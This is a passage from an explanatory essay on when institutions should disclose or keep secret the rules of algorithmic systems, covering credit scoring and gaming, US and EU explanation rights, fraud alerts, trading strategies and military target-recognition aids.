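The Kenyan results give an institution some reason to keep a rule secret, since disclosure made even the robust rule less accurate. But Hardt and colleagues warn that a rule can leak, and that outsiders can often work it out from the decisions. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards over several months to decipher a digital lender's approval rule, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. In Chile, according to research cited in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish led vendors to learn how inspections worked and evade them more effectively.

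Institutions that rely on secrecy often retrain their models when behaviour changes. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, this failed repeatedly. The standard rule put most of its weight on an input that people could easily change, and its error rose from 0.25 on the training data to about 4,200 once they did. Retraining moved the weight to other inputs, people changed those instead, and the next round moved it back. Every new rule looked accurate on its training data. The robust rule had an error of about 7 both before and after people responded. The researchers chose the settings to show how badly gaming can reduce a model's accuracy, so the gap would usually be smaller, but good results on recent data still don't prove that retraining has worked.

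Secrecy can also cause an institution to make more mistakes, even if nobody discovers the rule. Ghalme and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the extra mistakes the price of opacity. Suppose the lender has raised its threshold to 0.6 because it expects applicants to lower their utilisation, but it keeps the threshold secret and applicants believe it is 0.4. An applicant who scores 0.1 lowers her utilisation just enough to reach 0.4, and the lender refuses her. Another who scores 0.5 does nothing because she thinks she will pass, and the lender refuses her too. The lender loses everyone who scored between 0 and 0.6. It wanted these customers, and those able to raise their scores enough would have passed if they had known the threshold.

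If the lender had left its threshold at 0 and applicants believed it was −0.2, secrecy would have helped, because those trying to game the model would have stopped short of the real threshold. So the result depends on how far the lender has already adjusted its rule. In Ghalme and colleagues' example, scores are spread symmetrically around the correct cut-off and people underestimate the threshold. Secrecy then leads to more mistakes if the lender has raised its threshold by more than half the distance that applicants can move, which is 0.3 points in the loan example. The argument also assumes that people act on their best guess, but applicants who knew they were guessing might aim higher to be safe.

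*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) compares a firm's position with and without disclosure in a mathematical model of hiring. In the model, the firm benefits from disclosure under a broad set of conditions, and under some conditions its predictions become more accurate. Björkegren and colleagues describe one way that gaming can improve predictions. If the people an institution wants to select can change their behaviour more easily than others, the change helps to identify them. For example, an employer could announce that it values a difficult programming certificate, which good programmers can earn with less effort than weak ones. The certificate would help identify good programmers even if they learned nothing while earning it.

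Wang and colleagues' results show that disclosure can benefit a firm, but they do not show how often it does. According to a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, the study did not consider other reasons for secrecy, including competition. A firm could therefore gain from its applicants' response to disclosure but lose more when a rival copies its model. *From Opacity to Transparency* suggests that telling job candidates how an algorithm evaluates interviews may reduce their stress but encourage them to put on an act.

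Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that institutions exaggerate the danger of gaming. They ask how closely an input is tied to what the institution wants to know, how easily people can change it, and whether the changes lead to wrong decisions. Because all three matter, they conclude that people can game a system only in a narrow range of situations, even when the institution discloses a lot. This is a legal argument and doesn't measure how common those situations are. The Kenyan experiment shows that they exist, since the number of texts a person sends is loosely tied to income, people can change it easily, and the changes lead to wrong payments. The same three factors explain why an institution could safely disclose other inputs.

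### What an institution can safely disclose

Disclosing an input carries little risk when the input is hard to fake, or when changing it improves the outcome the institution cares about. The table shows how this applies to the four inputs of the loan model and one from the Kenyan experiment.

| Input | How someone could fake a better value | What a real improvement does | Risk of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
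| Credit utilisation on one date | Pay the card a few days early | Reduces debt | High |
| Late payments | Difficult if other lenders report them | Shows that she now pays on time | Low |
| Income | Overstate it, unless the lender checks | Makes repayment easier | Low if checked |
| Length of credit history | Difficult, since it mostly takes time | Gives the lender more evidence | Low |
| Number of texts sent | Send fewer texts | Nothing | High |

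A lender can often make an input safer by measuring it differently instead of hiding it. In the loan model, the most that an applicant can gain by gaming one input is

points gained = weight × value of approval ÷ cost per unit

For credit utilisation, this is 1.2 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.6. If the lender used her average balance over a year, one early payment would make little difference. If gaming then cost 8 a unit, she could gain only 1.2 × 1 ÷ 8 = 0.15 points. Someone who paid off a long-standing debt would still get credit for it as the average fell.

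Checking also makes gaming less worthwhile. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) points out that models of gaming have left out the risk of an audit. If the lender examined the bank statements of half the applicants and refused everyone it caught moving payments, approval through gaming would be worth 0.5 on average instead of 1. Applicants would then move at most 0.25 units and gain 0.3 points. An applicant who had really reduced her debt would pass the check.

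Applicants can't game a decision by using information that isn't an input to it, such as how to appeal or how often the model makes mistakes. The case for disclosure is weaker when the person has no honest way to improve, as with a fraudster or a military opponent, because any change they make is likely to be an attempt to evade the system.

Showing that changing an input improves the outcome is harder. A lender's records may show that people with low credit utilisation repay more often, but this doesn't prove that lowering it makes anyone more likely to repay. An applicant could clear her card by borrowing from a relative, for example, and owe just as much. To test this, the lender could compare the repayments of people who reapplied after acting on the reasons it gave them with those of other borrowers who had the same score. If the reapplicants defaulted more often, part of the improvement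 in their scores was probably gaming, and the lender would need a better measure of debt before telling more applicants to lower their utilisation.

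## Lending, fraud control and trading

A bank can use similar models to make lending decisions, check customers' payments for fraud and trade shares with its own money. It can't follow the same disclosure policy for all three, because the people who would use the information want different things. Most refused borrowers want to qualify honestly, a fraudster wants to avoid detection, and a rival trader wants to take the bank's profits.

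| Use | What an outsider normally learns | Who can see more | Why the bank withholds the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | The main reasons for a refusal | Supervisors and courts | Trade secrets and gaming |
| Fraud and money-laundering control | That the bank has stopped a payment, sometimes with a general reason | Supervisors and police | Evasion, and laws against warning suspects |
| Trading | Completed trades and some holdings, often after a delay | Exchanges and supervisors | Rivals could copy the strategy or trade against it |

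### The American duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A lender that refuses credit must either give its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them, so the law allows a layer of explanation that applicants receive only on request. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, these notices make lending decisions more transparent and help protect applicants from discrimination.

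Under the regulation, quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, the lender can't simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, sets no fixed number of reasons in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must still give every principal reason for the refusal, even one that seems to have little to do with credit, such as the age of the applicant's car.

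The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The notice for the invented loan model could therefore list only "credit utilisation" and "late payments". A copyist would learn almost nothing from it. The applicant could probably guess what to change, but if the notice listed the age of her car, she might not know whether the lender thought it too old or too new.

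The commentary also lets the lender choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with either the average for all applicants or the average for those who only just passed. Suppose applicants who only just pass the loan model have, on average, an income of 0.7, credit utilisation of 0.2, late payments of 0.1 and a length of history of −0.2, which gives a score of 0. The table shows how many points the refused applicant, who scored −1.75, lost on each input under each comparison.

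| Input | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| Late payments | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Income | None (she gained 0.40) | 0.16 |
| Length of history | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Her two main reasons are the same under either method. Both methods comply with the regulation, but the choice matters more for the second applicant, whose income the lender had wrongly recorded as 0. Compared with all applicants, he lost no points on income, so his notice would list only credit utilisation and late payments and would not lead him to the mistake. Compared with those who just passed, he lost 0.56 points on income, 0.36 on credit utilisation and 0.24 on late payments. Income would then head his list, giving him good reason to check it and find the mistake.

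Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that used a credit score must also tell the applicant the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent enquiries about the applicant's credit. The CFPB does not accept these factors as a substitute for the lender's own reasons, because the lender may have refused the applicant for something that isn't in the score.

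Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) distinguishes "rationale explainability", which covers the main drivers of a decision, from "model explainability", which covers every factor and how they combine. The law firm argues that American credit law requires only the first. That is a reasonable reading of the commentary, although the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored.

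### What remains after the CFPB withdrew its circulars

The CFPB had applied this duty to AI in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 said that a lender could not use an algorithm if its complexity kept the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. Circular 2023-03 said that a lender could not tick the closest reason on the regulation's sample form if that reason was inaccurate or too general.

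The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Under the notice quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the withdrawals are "not necessarily final", but the bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. The NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court.

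The duty to give reasons survived because it comes from the Act and the regulation. A lender that uses a neural network must still give accurate principal reasons, although the circular that ruled out complexity as an excuse no longer applies. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three main changes, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal. One removes the effects test, under which a policy could count as discriminatory because of its results. An applicant can't detect that kind of discrimination from her own notice, which shows only why the lender refused her.

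### The FICO score

Many American lenders use the FICO score. FICO keeps the formula secret but explains the score by publishing approximate weights for five categories.

| Category | Weight |
|---|---|
| Payment history | 35% |
| Amounts owed | 30% |
| Length of credit history | 15% |
| New credit | 10% |
| Mix of types of credit | 10% |

These weights describe people in general, and FICO says the importance of a category can vary from person to person. The individual layer consists of reason codes, short standard statements that accompany a score. One code, for example, means that a borrower's balances are too high compared with her credit limits. The lender can use the codes to provide the key factors that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires.

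Publishing weights is safe for FICO partly because each category combines many measurements. "Amounts owed" covers several kinds of debt, and the 30% doesn't show how many points a borrower loses at a given balance. The invented loan model has only one input in each category. The absolute values of its weights add up to 2.9, so the lender could publish them as 41% for credit utilisation, 28% for income, 21% for late payments and 10% for length of history. These percentages reveal the relative sizes of the weights. An outsider could guess the signs, find one point on the decision boundary with about eight applications, and then have a close copy of the rule. A small lender that imitated FICO's chart could therefore publish nearly its whole model by accident.

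FICO's categories also help people who want to game the score. Companies found a way to sell even length of credit history, which seems hard to fake. For a fee, they added a buyer as an authorised user on a stranger's old, well-managed credit card, and the card's history then appeared on the buyer's credit report. In 2007, FICO announced that its next version would ignore authorised users. It later reversed this decision because the change would also have hurt people who legitimately shared a spouse's card, and instead altered the formula to reduce the benefit of rented accounts. The gaming is well documented, but the size of lenders' resulting losses is much less certain. The episode also does not show that secrecy would have prevented the gaming, because anyone with a long credit history could have noticed that it helped their score.

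### The judgment in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) defined the content of that right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too weak. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

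The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order, claiming that a trade secret exempted it from saying more, and lost in 2019. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the company had already said enough, although the company had added nothing since. CK went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which asked an expert what a sufficient answer would contain.

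The expert wanted the company to give her the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check the answer, the company would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. That is close to full disclosure, and it would have involved other people's data as well as the company's formula.

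The CJEU held that CK had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not readily understand them. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse the company from explaining it. If its real assessment differed from the one it had described to CK, it also had to explain the difference.

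The judges suggested that a court could accept an explanation of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and an exact one can reveal a linear model. The judgment doesn't specify how precise the explanation must be, but a rounded target, such as "about half your present credit utilisation", would probably meet the purpose the judges described.

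A company can still claim that part of the explanation is a trade secret, but it must then give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much she may see. The CJEU therefore rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Staff at a data protection authority have a duty of professional secrecy, so the authority can examine material that it doesn't pass on. This creates two layers of access, in which CK receives an understandable account and an official can check it against the formula.

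### Later rulings and the AI Act

Courts have since had to decide when this right applies, because a credit agency usually supplies a score and leaves the decision to someone else. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a German regional court's judgment, makes that reliance easier to prove. If a company pays for scores, the court will presume that they strongly influenced its decision unless someone shows otherwise.

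In June 2026, the Austrian supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), limited the right to an explanation of a credit score. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score, and the data protection authority had ordered the credit agency to explain the logic behind it. A lower court upheld the order because a poor score could lead the company to refuse him credit automatically. The higher court overturned this ruling because nobody had established that the company had made such a decision about him. A person who wants to understand her score before applying for a loan may therefore have no right to this kind of explanation, although she can still ask what data the agency holds.

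A court in Wiesbaden applied the CJEU's test to SCHUFA late in 2025. The agency had given a score of 85.96% to a woman who wanted to borrow €5,000. Her bank treated the score as a sign of significantly increased to high risk, although her file contained no record of missed payments. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA must list the factors in order of their influence, explain how changes to her data would alter the score and say why the score meant high risk. It doesn't have to disclose its formula, its exact coefficients or its statistical comparison groups. According to a summary by the IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, general information is not enough, and the explanation must describe how SCHUFA produced this particular score.

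The Wiesbaden court allowed an appeal, and German courts have not all agreed. In 2025, one court rejected a claim for calculation parameters and weights because it regarded them as trade secrets. The safest conclusion is that a lender or credit agency in the EU must give individual reasons and some idea of what would change the result, but whether it may withhold exact weights depends on the case.

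Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025) describes a fine of that amount for a financial company that failed to explain why its automated system had rejected credit card applications. Some scoring may be unlawful even when it is explained. In a decision published by the campaign group noyb (2025), the Austrian data protection authority found that a company had violated a man's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions by calculating a "RiskIndicator" for him and passing it on. The company had also failed to inform him properly.

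Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training chapter on EU data protection and AI law, describes this right as narrower than the one in data protection law. The AI Act right covers the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision, but not the logic behind it.

Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Credit scoring falls under the earlier date. Article 86 is not in the chapter that contains those duties, so a lawyer could argue that it already applies. But it covers only systems classified as high-risk, and the classification rules are in the postponed chapter. Until a court decides,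 applicants should not count on Article 86 before December 2027.

### A credit score with a published formula

SCHUFA has gone further than the courts required. Its new score replaces more than 250 possible factors with twelve published criteria, each with a set number of points, so people can add up the points and check the result. SCHUFA calls it the first completely transparent credit score in the world, and says that consumers and companies now see the same score for the first time. The Wiesbaden judges noted the plan for the new score and saw no convincing reason for SCHUFA to keep its explanation of the old one so vague.

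PwC Legal reports that the reform also made several credit enquiries within 28 days count as one, so borrowers can compare offers without lowering their scores each time.

Publishing the formula has not made the score clear to everyone. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), describes complaints from people whose ratings fell from very good or excellent to "good", "acceptable" or "sufficient" although their finances hadn't changed. They could calculate the new score, but the point table didn't explain why it differed from the old one. *SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a survey in which most Germans had never looked up their score and hardly understood how it worked.

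The reform could eventually show whether publishing a credit formula leads to gaming, but it is too early to tell. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, about 25% of the companies that had used its industry scores had switched to the new one, and SCHUFA expected around half of all customers to use it by the end of 2026. A fair test would compare how well the score predicts missed payments before and after people learn how to raise their scores. If it predicts them equally well, SCHUFA's main loss will have been the secrecy of its formula.

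### Why banks withhold fraud alerts

Some people will change their behaviour only to evade a fraud detection system. If a bank disclosed that it stops the third payment made to a new account within an hour, a thief would make two payments and wait out the hour. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* notes that public authorities often cite such gaming as a reason to keep parts of their fraud models secret.

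Cash reporting shows that people do use published rules to avoid detection. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split a large deposit into several smaller ones to stay below the limit. Congress responded by making this a crime. Banks also look for patterns that suggest splitting, and they don't publish exactly what triggers an alert. The reporting threshold can be public because this second, secret layer catches some of the people who try to avoid it.

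Money-laundering law also forbids certain disclosures. An American bank that reports a suspicious transaction may not tell the people involved about the report or reveal anything that would show it exists. Britain and the EU have similar bans on "tipping off" suspects. The American ban doesn't make the underlying transactions secret, so a customer can still see her own payments. Banks usually keep their rules and thresholds secret by choice rather than because of these bans.

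| Information | Can the bank tell the customer? |
|---|---|
| It has refused her payment | Yes, and EU law normally requires it |
| A name or account number was wrong | Usually |
| Which rule or score caused the alert | Sometimes, but banks tend to withhold it to prevent evasion |
| It has reported her to the authorities | No |

Most people affected by a fraud alert may be innocent. Suppose a bank checks a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model catches 800 of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the 999,000 genuine payments, or 4,995. Although the model clears 99.5% of genuine payments, 86% of its 5,795 alerts concern honest customers. If the bank explained every alert, about six honest customers would receive an explanation for every fraudster who did.

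Banks can often help honest customers without describing their fraud detection model. A message asking "Did you make this payment?" reveals that a payment triggered an alert, but not why. The real customer can answer it, while a thief who has stolen only her card number can't. This works less well when the customer herself is the suspect, or when a fraudster has persuaded her to make the payment. A customer who has been persuaded would truthfully answer yes, so a specific warning about the scam may be more useful.

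### What a wrongly blocked customer can learn

The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires a bank that refuses a payment to tell the customer and, if possible, give its reasons and explain how to correct any factual mistake, unless another law forbids the disclosure. A bank that blocks a customer's card must also give its reasons, unless doing so would compromise security or break another law. A customer whose name resembles one on a sanctions list might therefore learn that the bank needs proof of identity, while a customer under investigation might receive only a general statement.

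She can also request her personal data, complain to the bank and, in many countries, take the complaint to an ombudsman. A data protection authority can investigate on her behalf and see material that she can't. Article 86 of the AI Act probably won't help her much, because the Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment concerned trade secrets and other people's data, not criminal investigations, so it doesn't entitle a suspected money launderer to see a bank's alerts. But its procedure is a sensible model. The bank could show an authority the alert and the evidence behind it, and the authority could order a correction without telling the customer which rule triggered the alert. The customer would have to trust the authority's check, but that is better than trusting the bank alone.

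Courts don't always accept that the fear of gaming justifies secrecy. In 2020, a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined data from several agencies to identify possible welfare and tax fraud. The government had withheld the risk model and its indicators, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour if they knew them. The court found that the legislation was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion into people's private lives. It expected people to have some way of checking the system, though it did not require the government to publish every indicator.

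It is easier to find examples of people evading a published threshold than evidence that explaining individual alerts causes harm. Telling one customer that her address was out of date reveals little that a fraudster could use, whereas publishing a full list of rules would reveal a great deal. Banks should therefore have to justify secrecy for each type of information, not for fraud control as a whole.

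Supervisors have also considered whether banks should use models that their own staff can't fully explain. *Managing Explanations* (2025), a Financial Stability Institute paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, discusses allowing such models when they perform better and the bank manages the added risk. Such models are easier to defend in fraud detection, where a person can review an alert before the bank closes an account, than in lending, where the applicant needs accurate reasons.

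### How a disclosed trading strategy loses money

A trading strategy can lose its value once rivals learn it, even if no one cheats. Suppose a fund notices that a share tends to recover by 10p after a large sale. It buys 100,000 shares after each such sale and makes £10,000 each time. If a rival learns the rule and buys the same number, the extra demand pushes the price up sooner. The two might then make 5p a share each, which cuts the fund's profit to £5,000, and if enough others copy the rule, the profit disappears.

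A rival who knows only what the fund will buy and when can also trade against it. Suppose the fund must buy a million shares by the end of the day, and the price is £10.00. The rival buys 200,000 first, which helps push the price to £10.05, then sells them to the fund. The fund pays 5p more for each of its million shares, or £50,000 in total. The rival makes at most £10,000, and the other sellers receive the rest.

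Index funds face a version of this problem because they have to follow published rules. In November 2020, the company that runs the S&P 500 announced that Tesla would join the index on 21 December. Traders then knew that funds tracking the index would have to buy Tesla shares around that date, so they could buy early and sell to those funds. Tesla's share price rose by about 70% between the announcement and the last close before it joined, though other news may have contributed.

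Some disclosure rules reduce the danger by allowing a delay. Large American investment managers must report many of their shareholdings each quarter, but they have up to 45 days after the quarter ends to do so. The public can see what they owned without learning what they plan to buy next. Delay works because information about past holdings becomes less useful to rivals as it ages. It works less well for source code, which may contain rules that the firm will use for years.

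### The dispute over trading code

In 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, sought easier access to the source code of firms that trade by algorithm. Its proposed rules, Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), would have required these firms to keep a record of their source code and make it available to the CFTC and the Justice Department on request, like ordinary business records. The agencies would not have needed a subpoena, which a firm can challenge.

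Supporters argued that regulators needed to reconstruct what had happened when an algorithm disrupted a market. They had a recent example in the American firm Knight Capital, which installed new trading code incorrectly in August 2012. Its system sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The case doesn't show, however, that an inspector with access to the code would have found the mistake in time.

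Trading firms objected that source code, unlike an ordinary business record, could reveal what they would do in future. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, argued that the proposal removed a basic legal protection and that the government might not keep the code safe. Hackers had recently stolen the personal records of more than 21 million people from another federal agency, the Office of Personnel Management.

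In November 2016, the CFTC revised the proposal to require staff to obtain either a subpoena or a "special call" approved by the commission before they could access source code. Giancarlo still opposed it because a special call would not have given firms the same protection as a subpoena. The CFTC never adopted the rule and withdrew it in 2020. Later that year, it adopted risk principles that require exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruptions caused by electronic trading, without giving the CFTC a new right to source code.

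Regulation AT never took effect, so its opponents' warning that firms could lose code through it was never tested, but it was plausible. In 2016, hackers broke into the filing system of another American regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and stole unpublished company results. The regulator later alleged that traders had made more than $4 million from them. The stolen files were not trading algorithms, but they show that confidential information held by a financial regulator can reach people who trade on it.

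American regulators can still obtain source code by subpoena during an investigation, and they can inspect the ordinary records of the firms they supervise. European supervisors have broader routine powers over firms that trade by algorithm. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, they can require a firm to describe its strategies, trading limits, risk controls and how it tests its systems, and they can ask for further information at any time. A description may be enough to check whether a firm has a working emergency stop, but an investigator may need to see the code to find out why the stop failed.

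## Military systems

A military opponent wants a system to fail while people depend on it, whereas a rival trader wants to profit from a firm's secrets. The opponent may have an intelligence service, captured equipment and years to prepare. But because the system's mistakes can kill people, those on its own side need to know more about it than a bank's customers need to know about the bank's system.

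### A target-recognition aid and its recipients

Suppose an army fits its reconnaissance drones with an aid that labels each vehicle in their video "armoured", "civilian" or "unknown". The aid can't fire weapons. An operator checks its labels and reports them to a commander, who decides what to do.

The operator may have only a few seconds for each label. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) recommends displays that convey as much critical information as possible for the least mental effort. For this aid, that means showing the label, a confidence figure, and a warning when the picture is unlike those in the tests. It also means marking the part of the vehicle that most influenced the label, so that the operator can look at it herself. She doesn't need a counterfactual explanation, which would describe how to make an armoured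 vehicle pass for a civilian one.

The commander needs to know how often the aid's labels are likely to be wrong in the area where it is used. Suppose the aid recognises 95% of armoured vehicles and wrongly labels 2% of civilian vehicles as armoured. In a town where 100 of 5,000 vehicles are armoured, it correctly labels 95 of them but also labels 98 civilian vehicles as armoured, so just over half of its "armoured" labels are wrong. At a front where 2,500 of 5,000 vehicles are armoured, only about 2% of those labels are wrong. A commander who knew only the 95% and 2% rates from testing might trust the labels equally in both places.

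A legal reviewer checks whether the planned use complies with the law of armed conflict, so she needs to know how the aid treats civilian vehicles, where the army tested it and what its labels mean. In 2015, American forces mistook a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban target and bombed it, killing 42 people. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), a group made up largely of US Army researchers, blame the strike on inadequate intelligence and poor communication. An aid that judges appearance can't determine whether the law protects a building or a vehicle, so the reviewer has to make sure that nobody takes "armoured" to mean "lawful target".

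The tester needs the model, its training data and every recorded failure. She also needs the counterfactuals that the operator does not get, because part of her job is to look for disguises that fool the model. Legislators need to know what the aid is for, what it cost, who approved it, which requirements the military waived, and how often a wrong label contributed to an attack on civilians. Few voters could judge a saliency map of a truck, so the public can instead have a shorter version of the legislators' account, from which they can judge whether the army investigates its mistakes.

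Even when the information is divided this way, someone remains responsible for the whole. Madison and colleagues use a framework for meaningful human control that requires people to understand how a system works in its surroundings, monitor its reliability, set explicit rules and limits for its use, and be able to judge whether using force is lawful. Pressing a button because a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation, doesn't count as control. None of the people who receive the aid's layers could meet all these conditions alone, so the commander must be able to get answers from the reviewer and the tester.

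### What an opponent could learn

| Information | Main recipients | What an opponent could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The part of each vehicle that decided its label | Operator | Imitate a harmless object |
| Error rates by weather and terrain | Commander and legal reviewer | Avoid the sensor |
| Number of drones and the areas they watch | Commander and legislators | Infer coverage |
| Weights, training data and recorded failures | Tester | Copy the system and practise against the copy |
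| General rules of use and the officials responsible | Legislators and the public | Little |

Disclosed error rates can be directly useful to an opponent. A detection aid might miss 5% of armoured vehicles in clear weather and 40% in fog. The commander needs both figures to decide when to send another kind of patrol, but an opponent could use them to decide when to move.

Budget figures can reveal how much of a front an army can watch. If the army reports that it has 40 drones and each can watch 10 kilometres of a 1,000-kilometre front, an opponent can work out that at least 60% of the front is unwatched at any moment. The army can give legislators the exact number in private and publish a spending total that covers several kinds of equipment.

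The risk also depends on how many explanations an opponent collects. He can learn little about the model from one marked picture on an operator's screen, but he could use a log of 50,000 to learn which features matter across many types of vehicle. The army should therefore protect the log more carefully than any one screen.

### Why secrecy can preserve effectiveness

Armed forces have long kept some equipment settings unused in peacetime so that opponents can't prepare for them. A radar, for example, might have signals that its crew never transmits before a war. The official American term for these settings is wartime reserve modes. It covers the characteristics and operating procedures of sensors, communications, navigation aids, threat recognition, weapons and countermeasures. A characteristic or procedure qualifies if it would add to military effectiveness when opposing commanders don't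 know or understand it before its first use, but they could exploit or neutralise it if they learned of it in advance.

Secrecy can make a countermeasure more effective until the enemy adapts. In the Second World War, British scientists found that strips of metal foil dropped from aircraft would fill German radar screens with false echoes. Britain held the foil back for more than a year, partly for fear that Germany would copy it, and first used it over Hamburg in July 1943. It lost 12 of 791 bombers that night, or 1.5%, compared with about 6% in earlier raids on the city. Other factors may have contributed, but the surprise clearly helped. Within months, German crews had new tactics and a radar that the existing foil didn't confuse. German scientists had also discovered the effect, and their commanders had kept it secret for fear that the enemy would copy it.

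Opponents can adapt without reading any documents. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *With Waveforms and Wits* describes contests between American aircraft that hunted radars and the missile crews who operated them. The crews learned from the aircraft's behavior to transmit false signals, and to fire first and switch on their tracking radar only at the last moment. In military doctrine, electromagnetic probing means deliberately sending signals into an opponent's equipment to find out how it works. This resembles the queries a copyist sends to a lender's model.

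The comparison with an AI model is imperfect because a recognition model, like the lender's decision boundary, is much harder to replace than a radar setting. An army could train a second model and keep it in reserve, but that model would have less exposure to real conditions, and its operators would have less practice with it. A radar's reserve mode is also meant to be secret from opposing commanders, while the army's own radar crew has to understand it for it to be of any use.

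### Captured equipment and shared software

An opponent who captures a working drone doesn't have to respect a query limit. If the drone's computer can label ten pictures a second, the opponent can collect 864,000 labels a day, and the army won't see an unusual pattern of requests. If the drone also stores the software that explains each label, the opponent can collect the explanations too. The army could keep the detailed explanations at a base and put only the operator's short version on equipment that may be lost, but a unit that lost its radio link would then have only the short version to rely on.

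The capture of one piece of equipment can compromise all others of the same design. When a Soviet pilot defected to Japan with his MiG-25 in 1976, American and Japanese specialists took the aircraft apart, and the Soviet Union later developed a version with a different radar. If every drone in a fleet runs the same model, the army may likewise have to replace the model in all of them after one is captured.

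Shared software creates a similar problem even when nothing is captured. If a contractor adapted the recognition aid from a public image model, an opponent can download and study that model. Researchers have repeatedly found that inputs that fool one image model often fool others trained on similar data, so the opponent may find weaknesses that the aid inherited. Hiding the aid's explanations wouldn't prevent this. The tester should therefore find out which parts of the aid are public before anyone decides how much secrecy protects it.

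### The rules on who must understand the system

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, revised in January 2023. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once switched on, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets that an operator has chosen. A weapon that cannot stay within its limits must end the engagement or get further input from its operator. Whether the directive covers the recognition aid would depend on how closely the aid was connected to a weapon.

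The directive requires technologies and data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". These people must be able to see how the technology works, check it, and explain it to someone else. The requirement applies in proportion to the harm that an unintended attack or outside interference could cause. The directive does not specify who the relevant personnel are, but for the aid, a sensible reading would include at least the tester, the legal reviewer and whoever trains the operators.

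A separate provision of the Department of Defense directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand. This is a less demanding standard than being able to audit the technology, so the directive contains a rough version of layered access. The same passage calls for protection against tampering, so its drafters evidently saw no conflict between securing a weapon against outsiders and explaining it to the people who operate it.

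Scharre (2023), an American defence analyst who annotated the directive, notes that the clause on relevant personnel was new. He links it to the spread of deep learning, whose results are often hard to explain, and to the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Under one of those principles, AI should be "traceable", meaning that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, and that methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. Neither the clause nor this principle gives the public a right to an explanation.

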